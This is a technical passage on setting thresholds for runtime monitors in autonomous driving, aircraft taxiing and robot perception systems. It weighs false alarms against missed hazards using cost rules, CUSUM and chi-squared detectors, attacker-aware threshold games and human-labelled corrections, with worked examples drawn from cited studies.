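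What drivers lose by switching a system off depends on what keeps running. The unexpected braking occurred only while cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was engaged, and drivers who turned these off still had emergency braking in the background. If drivers could switch off only the OOD monitor, those who did would leave the perception classifier controlling the car with nothing checking its inputs.

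### Taking another picture before stopping

Even a perfectly safe stop costs availability, the share of time in which the system does its job. If false alarms come after an average of T hours of operation and each interrupts the system for d hours, the share of time lost is

d / (T + d)

If a car has one false alarm per hour of driving and each alarm stops it for one minute, it is stopped 1.6% of the time. If it has to wait four hours for a technician after each alarm, it is stopped 80% of the time. Engineers can therefore improve availability by shortening the stops as well as by preventing false alarms.

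The least disruptive response to a suspect image is to take another one. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, studied this in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. From each camera image, a network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. A run-time guard then checks values inside the network against rules learned from 5,554 other images. Each rule describes a pattern associated with an error of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees, so the guard is designed to detect wrong outputs rather than unfamiliar images. If an image fails the check, the system reads the camera again, and it aborts after a set number of consecutive failures.

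The guard passed 9,125 of 11,108 images, or 82.1%. The network chose the correct heading class, out of three, for 76% of the passed images, compared with 70% of all images. However, it also chose the correct class for 840 of the 1,983 images that the guard rejected. Not all 840 were necessarily false alarms, because the network may have estimated the position wrongly for some of them, or made a heading error within the class.

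Suppose the aircraft aborts after three failures in a row. If successive images are independent, the probability of this at any one decision is 0.179³, or about 0.6%. The probability of at least one abort within 100 decisions is

1 − (1 − 0.0057)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 43%

Almost half of all taxi runs of that length would end in an abort under ordinary conditions. Păsăreanu and colleagues allow ten readings in their model. If failures were independent, an abort would then occur only once in about 30 million decisions. They report abort probabilities on the order of one in a million over four steps, based on deliberately conservative confidence intervals.

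However, successive images are probably correlated, like the video frames discussed earlier. The table shows the chance of an abort within 100 decisions if 17.9% of images still fail overall but a failure makes the next image more likely to fail. The calculation assumes that each result depends only on the one before.

| Chance that another failure follows a failure | Abort after 3 failures | After 5 | After 10 |
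|---|---|---|---|
| 17.9% (independent) | 43% | 1.8% | 0.0003% |
| 50% | 94% | 50% | 2% |
| 80% | 95% | 84% | 45% |
| 100% (same result for the whole run) | 18% | 18% | 18% |

When failures persist 80% of the time, ten readings offer about as much protection as three independent ones. The last row is lower in places because all the failures fall in the same 18% of runs, but those runs abort no matter how many readings the system allows. Waiting longer between pictures would make the pictures less alike, but the aircraft would have to stay still or move without a new estimate.

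The study also treats the failure rate as the same in every position and heading, although in its own data the guard rejected 21% of images taken while the aircraft was heading roughly straight and only 5% of those taken while it was turned to the left. At 21%, the three-failure rule gives a 62% chance of an abort within 100 decisions, even if the images are independent.

To see how the guard affects the aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues used a probabilistic model of the whole loop, with a handful of possible positions and headings. The guard lowered the probability of leaving the taxiway, defined as straying more than 8 metres from the line, and of turning more than 35 degrees away from it. For an aircraft that starts on the line and heads straight, their published transition probabilities imply these risks over the first three control steps:

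| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Turns too far | 1.7% | 0.8% |

In this model, the guard halves both risks with almost no downside, because most false alarms only make the system take another picture. The remaining risk is far too high for a real aircraft. The model also assumes that conditions never change, so we can't use it to predict what the guard would do in a snowstorm.

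### Keeping a safe fallback within reach

Taking another picture delays the fallback but doesn't make it safer. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) considers a delivery drone that lands when its camera network becomes unreliable. If the drone lands wherever it is at the time, it may come down in trees or on a busy road.

Their solution is to prepare the fallback before any alarm. They first define a recovery set, a group of states in which the system can remain safe without the camera network. For the drone, this could be every state in which it is on the ground, at rest and away from the road. The controller then uses model predictive control (MPC), which means that it plans several steps ahead, carries out one step and plans again:

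1. It makes a normal plan and a fallback plan. The fallback plan must end in the recovery set without using the camera network, even under the worst expected wind and the worst camera error within a chosen limit.
2. It requires both plans to begin with the same action, and carries out that action.
3. If the monitor stays silent, it makes two new plans from the next camera estimate.
4. If the monitor raises an alarm, it carries out the rest of the last fallback plan, which it made before the alarm.

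In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road. One controller slowed the drone down, kept a landing place on the near side within reach, and crossed only once it had found a plan for landing on the far side. Another controller looked for a fallback only after the camera had failed, and its drone crash-landed on the road.

This protection makes the drone fly more cautiously on every trip, even when there is no alarm. A higher limit on camera error makes normal flight more cautious but triggers the fallback less often.

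Sinha and colleagues calibrate their monitor to limit missed detections, whereas the conformal tests described earlier limit false alarms. They collect runs in which the camera error exceeds the limit, record the anomaly score when it first does so, and use these scores to choose the threshold. With A such runs, the monitor can support a risk tolerance δ only if A is greater than 1/δ − 1, so a tolerance of 5% requires at least 20 failures. With fewer, the alarm would have to sound continuously. The guarantee holds if later failures resemble the recorded ones, but it doesn't limit false alarms, which have to be measured.

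A flight-simulator experiment tested the method on a taxiing aircraft. The aircraft's camera network was trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings, but the test runs could include rain, snow or darkness. The monitor used an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. With 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing, the share of false alarms was close to zero for risk tolerances down to 5%. At a tolerance of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway.

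Here a false alarm means a stop in a run where the camera error never exceeded its limit. Just over 80% of the runs that the monitor interrupted would have ended in a failure without it. In the other nearly one-fifth, the aircraft would have stayed on the runway anyway, so by a stricter standard those stops were also unnecessary. The method has no way to resume normal operation after an alarm, so after a false alarm the aircraft stays where it stopped for the rest of the run.

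For the braking car, the same approach would mean keeping a safe stopping place within reach, such as the hard shoulder of a motorway. This is harder than stopping an aircraft on an empty runway because the car would have to steer through traffic without its camera network. It would rely on its remaining sensors, which Sinha and colleagues assume are always accurate.

A later method does without a single alarm that ends the mission. Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, let the safety margin grow with the perception network's uncertainty:

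margin = largest ratio of error to uncertainty in the calibration data × current uncertainty

If the largest ratio is 0.5 metres per unit, an uncertainty of 0.2 gives a margin of 10 centimetres, and an uncertainty of 2 gives 1 metre. A safety filter then changes the planned control as little as possible while allowing for an error of that size. In simulations, the method kept a small racing car with lidar and a four-legged robot with a camera safe in unfamiliar conditions.

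With this method, a spurious rise in uncertainty briefly makes the vehicle move more cautiously, until the uncertainty falls. But the ratio comes from nominal data and may not hold elsewhere. Yun and Azizan also discard calibration examples whose uncertainty is far from the average, because an example with a real error but almost no uncertainty would make the margin so large that the filter would hardly let the vehicle move. Yet such examples are the confident mistakes that a vehicle most needs protection from.

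### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

To compare monitors, engineers need to measure both the errors each one prevents and the correct operation it interrupts. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) uses three measures from an earlier evaluation framework. In the table for the landing aircraft, safety gain corresponds to the wrong outputs caught, residual hazard to the wrong outputs missed, and availability cost to the correct outputs rejected, each as a share of all images.

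The safety gain and the residual hazard always add up to the perception network's error rate. In the TaxiNet study, if only the heading class counts, the safety gain is 10.3%, the residual hazard is 19.7% and the availability cost is 7.6%.

Salvi and colleagues applied the measures to an object detector on real driving images. Their monitor uses readable rules about conditions such as weather, time of day and brightness. They compared it with standard classifiers trained on the same data and with a monitor that raises alarms at random. In one test, only failing to detect a stopped car ahead counted as a hazardous error. An alarm on any other image, even one in which the detector had missed something harmless, counted as a loss of availability.

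| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Needless alarms per hazard caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43% | 280 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.22% | 0.35% | 39% | 180 |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 40% | 350 |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 77% | 160 |
| Salvi and colleagues' rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3% | – |

The neural-network monitor has the highest safety gain because it raises an alarm on more than three-quarters of all images. It caught about 85% of the hazardous errors, while random alarms at the same rate would have caught about 77%. The rule-based monitor interrupted the system least but caught none of the hazardous errors. Salvi and colleagues attribute this to their choice of driving conditions, in which the detector was already fairly reliable and left a monitor little to improve.

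The differences are based on about a dozen hazardous errors, so they are very uncertain. The figures are also inconsistent. The safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the detector's rate of hazardous errors, which should be the same in every row, but their sum ranges from 0.38% to 0.57%.

When every missed object counted as an error, the rule-based monitor did slightly better. It had a safety gain of 1.8% and an availability cost of 1.4%, so 55% of its alarms were useful, compared with about 41% for random alarms. But the residual hazard was 40%, which means the monitor caught only about one error in 24.

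All three measures count images, but the effect of a false alarm depends on how the system responds to it. An availability cost of 7.6% hardly matters if the aircraft can take another picture, but if each of those alarms triggered a permanent stop, the aircraft would rarely complete a run.

The definitions also treat every alarm as safe, so a needless stop that causes a rear-end collision counts only as lost availability. The neural network in the table raises 160 needless alarms for each hazard it catches. If every alarm made the car brake, and more than one in 160 needless stops led to a crash as serious as the one avoided, the monitor would make the car more dangerous.

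## How should the threshold be set when both errors have a price?

An engineer who can assign a numerical loss to a needless stop and to a missed hazard can calculate a threshold instead of borrowing one from a benchmark. The calculation is short, but it also requires the probability of a harmful departure from nominal inputs, which is hard to estimate and, for attacks, may depend on the threshold itself.

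### The cheapest rule

Let π be the probability that a given decision concerns an attack or a harmful departure. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss, meaning the harm an alarm would have prevented. The monitor receives evidence x, such as a score, with probability density f₀(x) under nominal conditions and f₁(x) under harmful ones.

1. An alarm is wasted if conditions are nominal. Raising one on x therefore adds (1 − π) × f₀(x) × C_FA to the average cost.
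2. Silence does damage if conditions are harmful, so it adds π × f₁(x) × C_M.
3. The average cost is lowest if the monitor takes the cheaper option for every x, which means raising an alarm when

f₁(x) / f₀(x) > (1 − π) × C_FA / (π × C_M)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely the evidence is under harmful conditions than under nominal ones. If π is one in a million and a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the right side is 0.999999 / (0.000001 × 10,000), or almost exactly 100.

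Evidence at this threshold raises the probability of harm from one in a million to about one in 10,000. Nearly all alarms at that level are false because of the base-rate effect described earlier for attacks. They are still worth raising because preventing one miss makes up for 10,000 false alarms.

The threshold falls to 10 if the engineer's estimate of π is ten times too high and rises to 1,000 if it is ten times too low. The table shows the average cost of these mistakes per million decisions, counted in false alarms. It assumes that π really is one in a million and that the scores follow the earlier pair of bell curves, two standard deviations apart. In the last column, each decision combines five independent frames.

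| Assumed π | Threshold | Cost with one frame | Cost with five frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 21,300 | 3,400 |
| 1 in a million (correct) | 100 | 9,500 | 1,700 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,000 | 9,900 | 2,500 |
| No monitor | – | 10,000 | 10,000 |

With one frame per decision, even the correct threshold reduces expected loss by only 5%, because the monitor still misses 90% of the harmful frames. Overestimating π makes the expected loss more than twice what it would be without a monitor. With five frames per decision, the correct threshold reduces expected loss by 83%, and the monitor is still well worth having if the estimate of π is off by a factor of ten in either direction.

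### Why π is hard to know

The value of π depends on what counts as one decision. A one-in-a-million chance per frame is about a 7% chance per hour of driving. An engineer who uses a per-trip estimate for single frames will therefore set the threshold far too low.

Engineers can estimate how often natural departures occur by counting foggy days or animals on the road, but past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025), in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, note that intelligent attackers may not behave as the designer expects and may wait a long time while they learn about the system. A year without attacks could therefore mean either that nobody is interested or that someone is preparing. Attackers can also respond to the monitor, so lowering the threshold may reduce π.

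The density f₁ is just as uncertain. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, warn that assuming particular statistics for attacks can limit the range of attacks a detector catches. A monitor can still use an assumed density in place of f₁. The power martingale described earlier does this. Its multiplier e·p^(e−1) is a probability density for the p-value p, so the martingale is a likelihood ratio. Applying the cost rule to it gives the threshold with the lowest cost only if the p-values of harmful inputs follow that density.

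### What a higher threshold costs in time

When a departure lasts for many frames, the damage often depends on how late the alarm comes. The braking car, travelling at 90 km/h and 100 metres from a stationary car, needs 39 metres to stop at 8 m/s². It can continue for 2.4 seconds, or 49 frames, before it has to brake, and an alarm at any point in that time prevents the collision. If it starts braking after 2.5 seconds, it hits the stationary car at 18 km/h, and after 3 seconds at 54 km/h. A delivery robot moving at 1 metre per second, five metres from a kerb and able to stop in half a metre, has 4.5 seconds before it must brake.

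Suppose each foggy frame adds 0.1 on average to the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The ratio then takes about 46 frames to reach a threshold of 100, and the car stops 3 metres short of the obstacle. It takes about 69 frames to reach a threshold of 1,000, and the car hits the obstacle at about 73 km/h. An engineer who underestimated π by a factor of ten would choose the higher threshold. If each frame added 1 instead of 0.1, the ratio would reach the two thresholds in about 5 and 7 frames, and the mistake would not matter here.

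Rules that combine several readings before raising an alarm can cause most of the detection delay. In *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017), the test statistic usually crossed its threshold one control step after an attack began. To filter out brief faults, the monitor waited for several crossings within a short window, which raised the average delay to 0.35 seconds for sensor attacks and 0.61 seconds for actuator attacks.

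*CASAD* (2019), a detector for attacks on a car's internal network, plots delay against the likelihood of false alarms and picks a threshold from the curve by eye. This choice implies an exchange rate between delay and false alarms, but the method doesn't require stating it.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, make the exchange rate explicit. They monitor a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, and they want a monitor that minimises

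false-positive rate + λ × detection time

The false-positive rate is the share of successful runs in which the monitor raises an alarm. The detection time is the average time to the alarm in failed runs where the monitor raises one. The number λ sets how many false alarms the engineer would accept for faster detection.

The paper's own monitor reads the model's internal values and estimates how much of the task remains. If a task normally takes 200 steps, about half should remain at step 100. An estimate of 80% at that point gives a score of 0.3, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds its threshold. The paper compares it with SAFE, which learns from labelled failures, and Robometer, a large vision-language model that judges progress from video. The middle columns show the share of failures caught in simulation at a 5% false-positive rate, and the last column shows the average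 detection time as a fraction of the run.

| Monitor | Caught by halfway | Caught by the end | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 19% | 64% | 0.60 |
| SAFE, recurrent version | 37% | 72% | 0.53 |
| SAFE, simple version | 8% | 77% | 0.75 |
| Robometer, not fine-tuned | 8% | 33% | 0.67 |

The table reveals a flaw in the objective. If all four monitors had the same false-positive rate, Robometer would score better than the simple version of SAFE for any λ, although it catches fewer than half as many failures. Failures that a monitor never catches don't count towards its detection time. A fuller objective would charge for them as well:

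(1 − π) × C_FA × F + π × (q × C_M + (1 − q) × c × T)

Here π is the probability that a run fails, F is the false-positive rate, q is the share of failures missed, T is the detection time and c is the damage per unit of delay. A sensible λ depends on π. Half of the runs in this experiment failed, so a λ that suited it would put far too much weight on speed in a system that fails once in a million runs. Treating c as constant is also a simplification, since the first 2.4 seconds of delay do no damage in the braking car.

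### Tuning to a chosen false-alarm rate

Engineers who don't know π or f₁ can choose a false-alarm rate they can afford and work out the threshold from nominal behaviour alone. Murguia and Ruths explain how to do this for a system with ordinary sensors. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a system's state from noisy measurements, predicts the next readings. The residual r is the difference between the actual readings and the prediction, and the monitor computes

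z = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the residuals. This has the same form as the squared Mahalanobis distance used for images. If the noise is Gaussian, z follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per sensor.

A chi-squared detector raises an alarm when z exceeds a threshold α. With two sensors, nominal readings exceed α with probability e^(−α/2), so a 1% false-alarm rate requires α = −2 × ln(0.01) = 9.21. A 10% rate requires 4.61. For one false alarm per 1,000 hours at 20 readings per second, the threshold is 36.2.

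A CUSUM detector adds up z and subtracts an allowance b at each time step. Since z averages 2 under nominal conditions with two sensors, Murguia and Ruths require b to be greater than 2. With a smaller allowance, the total would keep rising in normal operation and eventually pass any threshold. They choose the threshold τ so that the average run length, the mean number of time steps before a false alarm, is the inverse of the desired false-alarm rate. There is no exact formula for this, so they divide the range from 0 to τ into small intervals, calculate the probability of moving from each interval to every other, and use those probabilities to find the average run length. They then adjust τ until it matches the target. For a simulated chemical reactor with a target false-alarm rate of 2%, the measured rates were between 1.8% and 2.0%.

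They also calculate how far an attacker who controls every sensor reading could push the filter's estimate of the system's state without setting off an alarm. The long-run limit on this error is proportional to √α for the chi-squared detector and to √b for CUSUM, with the same constant in both cases. For two sensors and b just above 2, this gives:

| False-alarm rate | √α | √b | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
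| 10% | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 3.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 1 in 72 million | 6.0 | 1.4 | 4.3 |

Under Murguia and Ruths's formula, the chi-squared limit is at least twice as large only for rates below about 2%, although they state that this holds between 1% and 10%.

With a chi-squared detector, making false alarms rarer raises the limit on the error an undetected attacker can cause. With CUSUM, the engineer can raise τ without changing the long-run limit, because a small push repeated at every step still accumulates. A higher τ does allow a larger initial push, whose effect fades, and it delays detection. These limits are upper bounds, so the actual difference between the detectors may be smaller. In the reactor simulation, where b was twice the minimum, the ratio was 1.28.

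*Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (Tunga, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) studies a compromise that sums z over the last few readings. For a constant push, with two sensors and a 1% false-alarm rate, a window of five readings lowers the table's figure of 3.0 to about 2.2. The paper's formula gives a smaller number because it divides by the window length, but under the paper's alarm condition it should divide by the square root of that length.

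All these results assume a linear system with Gaussian noise, and a camera network satisfies neither assumption. Suppose one reading in 20 is three times as noisy as the rest, perhaps because of glare, and the engineer has measured the overall covariance correctly. With two sensors, a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate then produces a rate of 2.6%. A threshold set for one false alarm per 1,000 hours produces more than 200 an hour, because it depends on the extreme tail, where the Gaussian assumption is least accurate.

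The limits on an attacker also apply only to systems that settle when left alone. A car that has drifted half a metre sideways does not return to its lane without steering, so the limits don't cover its position. In systems that don't settle, an undetected attack may increase the error indefinitely.

Das and colleagues relax one of these assumptions. Their detector requires only a known upper bound on the noise covariance and a noise distribution whose tails fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's, and they give a formula for the threshold. It performed about as well as an optimal CUSUM test in their simulations. The system must still be linear, and the false-alarm guarantee covers only attackers who act intermittently.

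### When the attacker knows the threshold

Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, treat the choice of threshold as a game. The defender moves first and picks a threshold η. The attacker knows η and decides when to start an attack, which then continues until the monitor detects it. If an undetected attack does damage D(k) at time step k, the attacker's gain is

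D(k_a) + D(k_a + 1) + … + D(k_a + δ(η))

where k_a is the starting time and δ(η) is the detection delay. The defender loses the same amount, plus C × FP(η) × T for investigating false alarms, where C is the cost of each, FP(η) is their rate and T is the number of time steps. For every possible threshold, the defender works out the attacker's best starting time, then chooses the threshold with the smallest total loss.

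Ghafouri and colleagues applied this to a water network over 24 hours, with damage proportional to hourly demand. With each false alarm counted as a loss of 8, the best fixed threshold gave a detection delay of six hours. An attacker could then do the most damage, 99, by starting at hour 9, and the defender's total loss was 181.86.

A fixed threshold wastes money at night, when an attack would do little damage but false alarms cost just as much. The defender can instead vary the threshold over the day, paying a fee for each change. To find the best schedule, the method finds the cheapest one that keeps damage within a cap whenever the attack starts, and repeats this for every possible cap. With a fee of 10, the best schedule allowed a detection delay of 23 hours from hour 1 to hour 11, one hour from hour 12 to hour 15, and three hours for most of the rest of the day. The worst attack then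 did damage of 39, and the total loss fell to 138.88. The advantage over a fixed threshold disappeared when each change cost 45 or more.

The game doesn't need π because it assumes an attack will happen. This assumption makes the resulting detector very sensitive. The published losses imply that the best fixed threshold raised false alarms in about 43% of hours. If an attack came on only one day in 100, the expected loss from attacks would fall from 99 to about 1, while the loss from false alarms would stay at 83, so a much higher threshold would give a lower total loss. The attacker in this game also chooses only when to attack and is always caught in the end, unlike the attacker in Murguia and Ruths's analysis, who never sets off an alarm.

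A car could vary its threshold with speed and surroundings, but the cost of a false alarm would vary too, although Ghafouri and colleagues keep it constant. Under the cost rule, the threshold should follow the current ratio of the false-alarm cost to the cost of a miss. It should be lower when a pedestrian is near the road and higher when another car is following closely.

### Correcting the threshold with human labels

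Engineers can also start without knowing the departures and learn from those that occur. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak do this in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) for systems such as medical scanners, where an expert can examine a suspicious input. They want to keep the rate of missed detections, which they call "false positives", below 5%.

1. At first, the system sends every input to an expert, who labels it as nominal or OOD.
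2. For each possible threshold, it calculates the share of the labelled OOD inputs that would have passed as nominal.
3. It adds a margin for uncertainty, which shrinks as labels accumulate, and adopts the most lenient threshold for which the total is at most 5%.
4. From then on, the expert labels every flagged input and a random 20% of the others. Each OOD input found in the random sample counts five times, to stand for those that nobody checked.

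In a simulation where 20% of inputs were OOD, the system needed 1,770 inputs on average before it could let any pass without a label. With 2.5% OOD, it needed 14,167. Both figures correspond to about 354 OOD examples. If one input in a million were OOD, collecting 354 OOD examples would take about 4,900 hours of video at 20 frames per second, with a person labelling every frame.

Even this is optimistic, because the experiments used a smaller margin than the proof requires. With 1,000 candidate thresholds, the required margin would take roughly 17,000 OOD examples. The guarantee also assumes that the kind of OOD input stays the same. When it changes, the system can discard old labels and start again, but it must then send every input to the expert for a while.

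*ASAT*, a follow-up by Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), uses the same labels to retrain the score as well as the threshold. On CIFAR-10 images, starting from the energy score, this raised the share of accepted nominal images by more than 40% while missed detections stayed below 5%. When the OOD images changed to a harder kind, the retrained score at first missed more of them than a fixed score did, because it had specialised in the old ones, but it then recovered. Yamada and colleagues assume that the labels are correct, and they haven't tested the method on changes such as noise or lower resolution.

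For a car, checking 20% of unflagged frames would mean labelling about four frames per second. Engineers could instead label a small sample overnight and adjust the threshold for later drives, but the margin would shrink more slowly.

### More than one threshold

A monitor can trigger a response short of stopping the system. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) let a two-label classifier abstain when an input falls between two boundaries, and the system can then prompt a person to take over. They prove that widening the region between the boundaries reduces errors on attacked inputs but increases errors on nominal ones, wherever the boundaries lie. This follows almost directly from their definitions, which count an abstention as an error on a nominal input but not on an attacked one.

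Adding prices shows where the boundaries should go. Suppose a needless slowdown costs 0.05 of a needless stop, and slowing down prevents 60% of the harm that a stop would prevent. With π at one in a million and a miss at 10,000, the average costs for a likelihood ratio L are approximately:

| Response | Cost if nominal | Expected cost of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 0.01 × L |
| Slow down | 0.05 | 0.004 × L |
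| Stop | 1 | 0 |

Slowing down has a lower expected loss than continuing when L exceeds about 8, and stopping has a lower expected loss than slowing down when L exceeds about 240. These two thresholds replace the single threshold of 100. If each foggy frame adds 0.1 to the logarithm of L, as before, the car starts to slow after about 21 frames instead of braking after 46, and it stops only if the evidence continues to grow. The loss values are invented, and a real slowdown would prevent much less harm if the obstacle were already close. Handing control to a person would also require a loss value for the seconds before the person reacts, which Al Makdah and colleagues leave out.

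### What each method needs in advance

| Method | What engineers must know beforehand |
|---|---|
| Cost rule | π, both costs, and how the evidence behaves under nominal and harmful conditions |
| Chosen false-alarm rate (Murguia and Ruths) | A linear model of the system and the covariance of its Gaussian noise |
| Das and colleagues | A linear model and an upper bound on the noise |
| Threshold game (Ghafouri and colleagues) | Damage at each time, the cost of a false alarm, and the delay and false-alarm rate at each threshold |
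| Human labels (Vishwakarma and colleagues) | Nothing about the departures, but they must stay of the same kind while experts label hundreds of them |
| Graded responses | Everything in the cost rule, plus the price of each response and the harm it prevents |

For a camera classifier, a chosen false-alarm rate is the easiest place to start, because engineers can set the threshold from scores measured on complete nominal drives instead of the chi-squared formula. They can then use the cost rule to calculate how many times worse a miss must be than a needless stop for that threshold to be the best choice. With the two bell curves and π at one in a million per frame, this ratio is about 275,000 for a 5% false-alarm rate and about 110 for one false alarm per 1,000 hours. If the people responsible for the car would reject the implied ratio, they should change the threshold or find better evidence.
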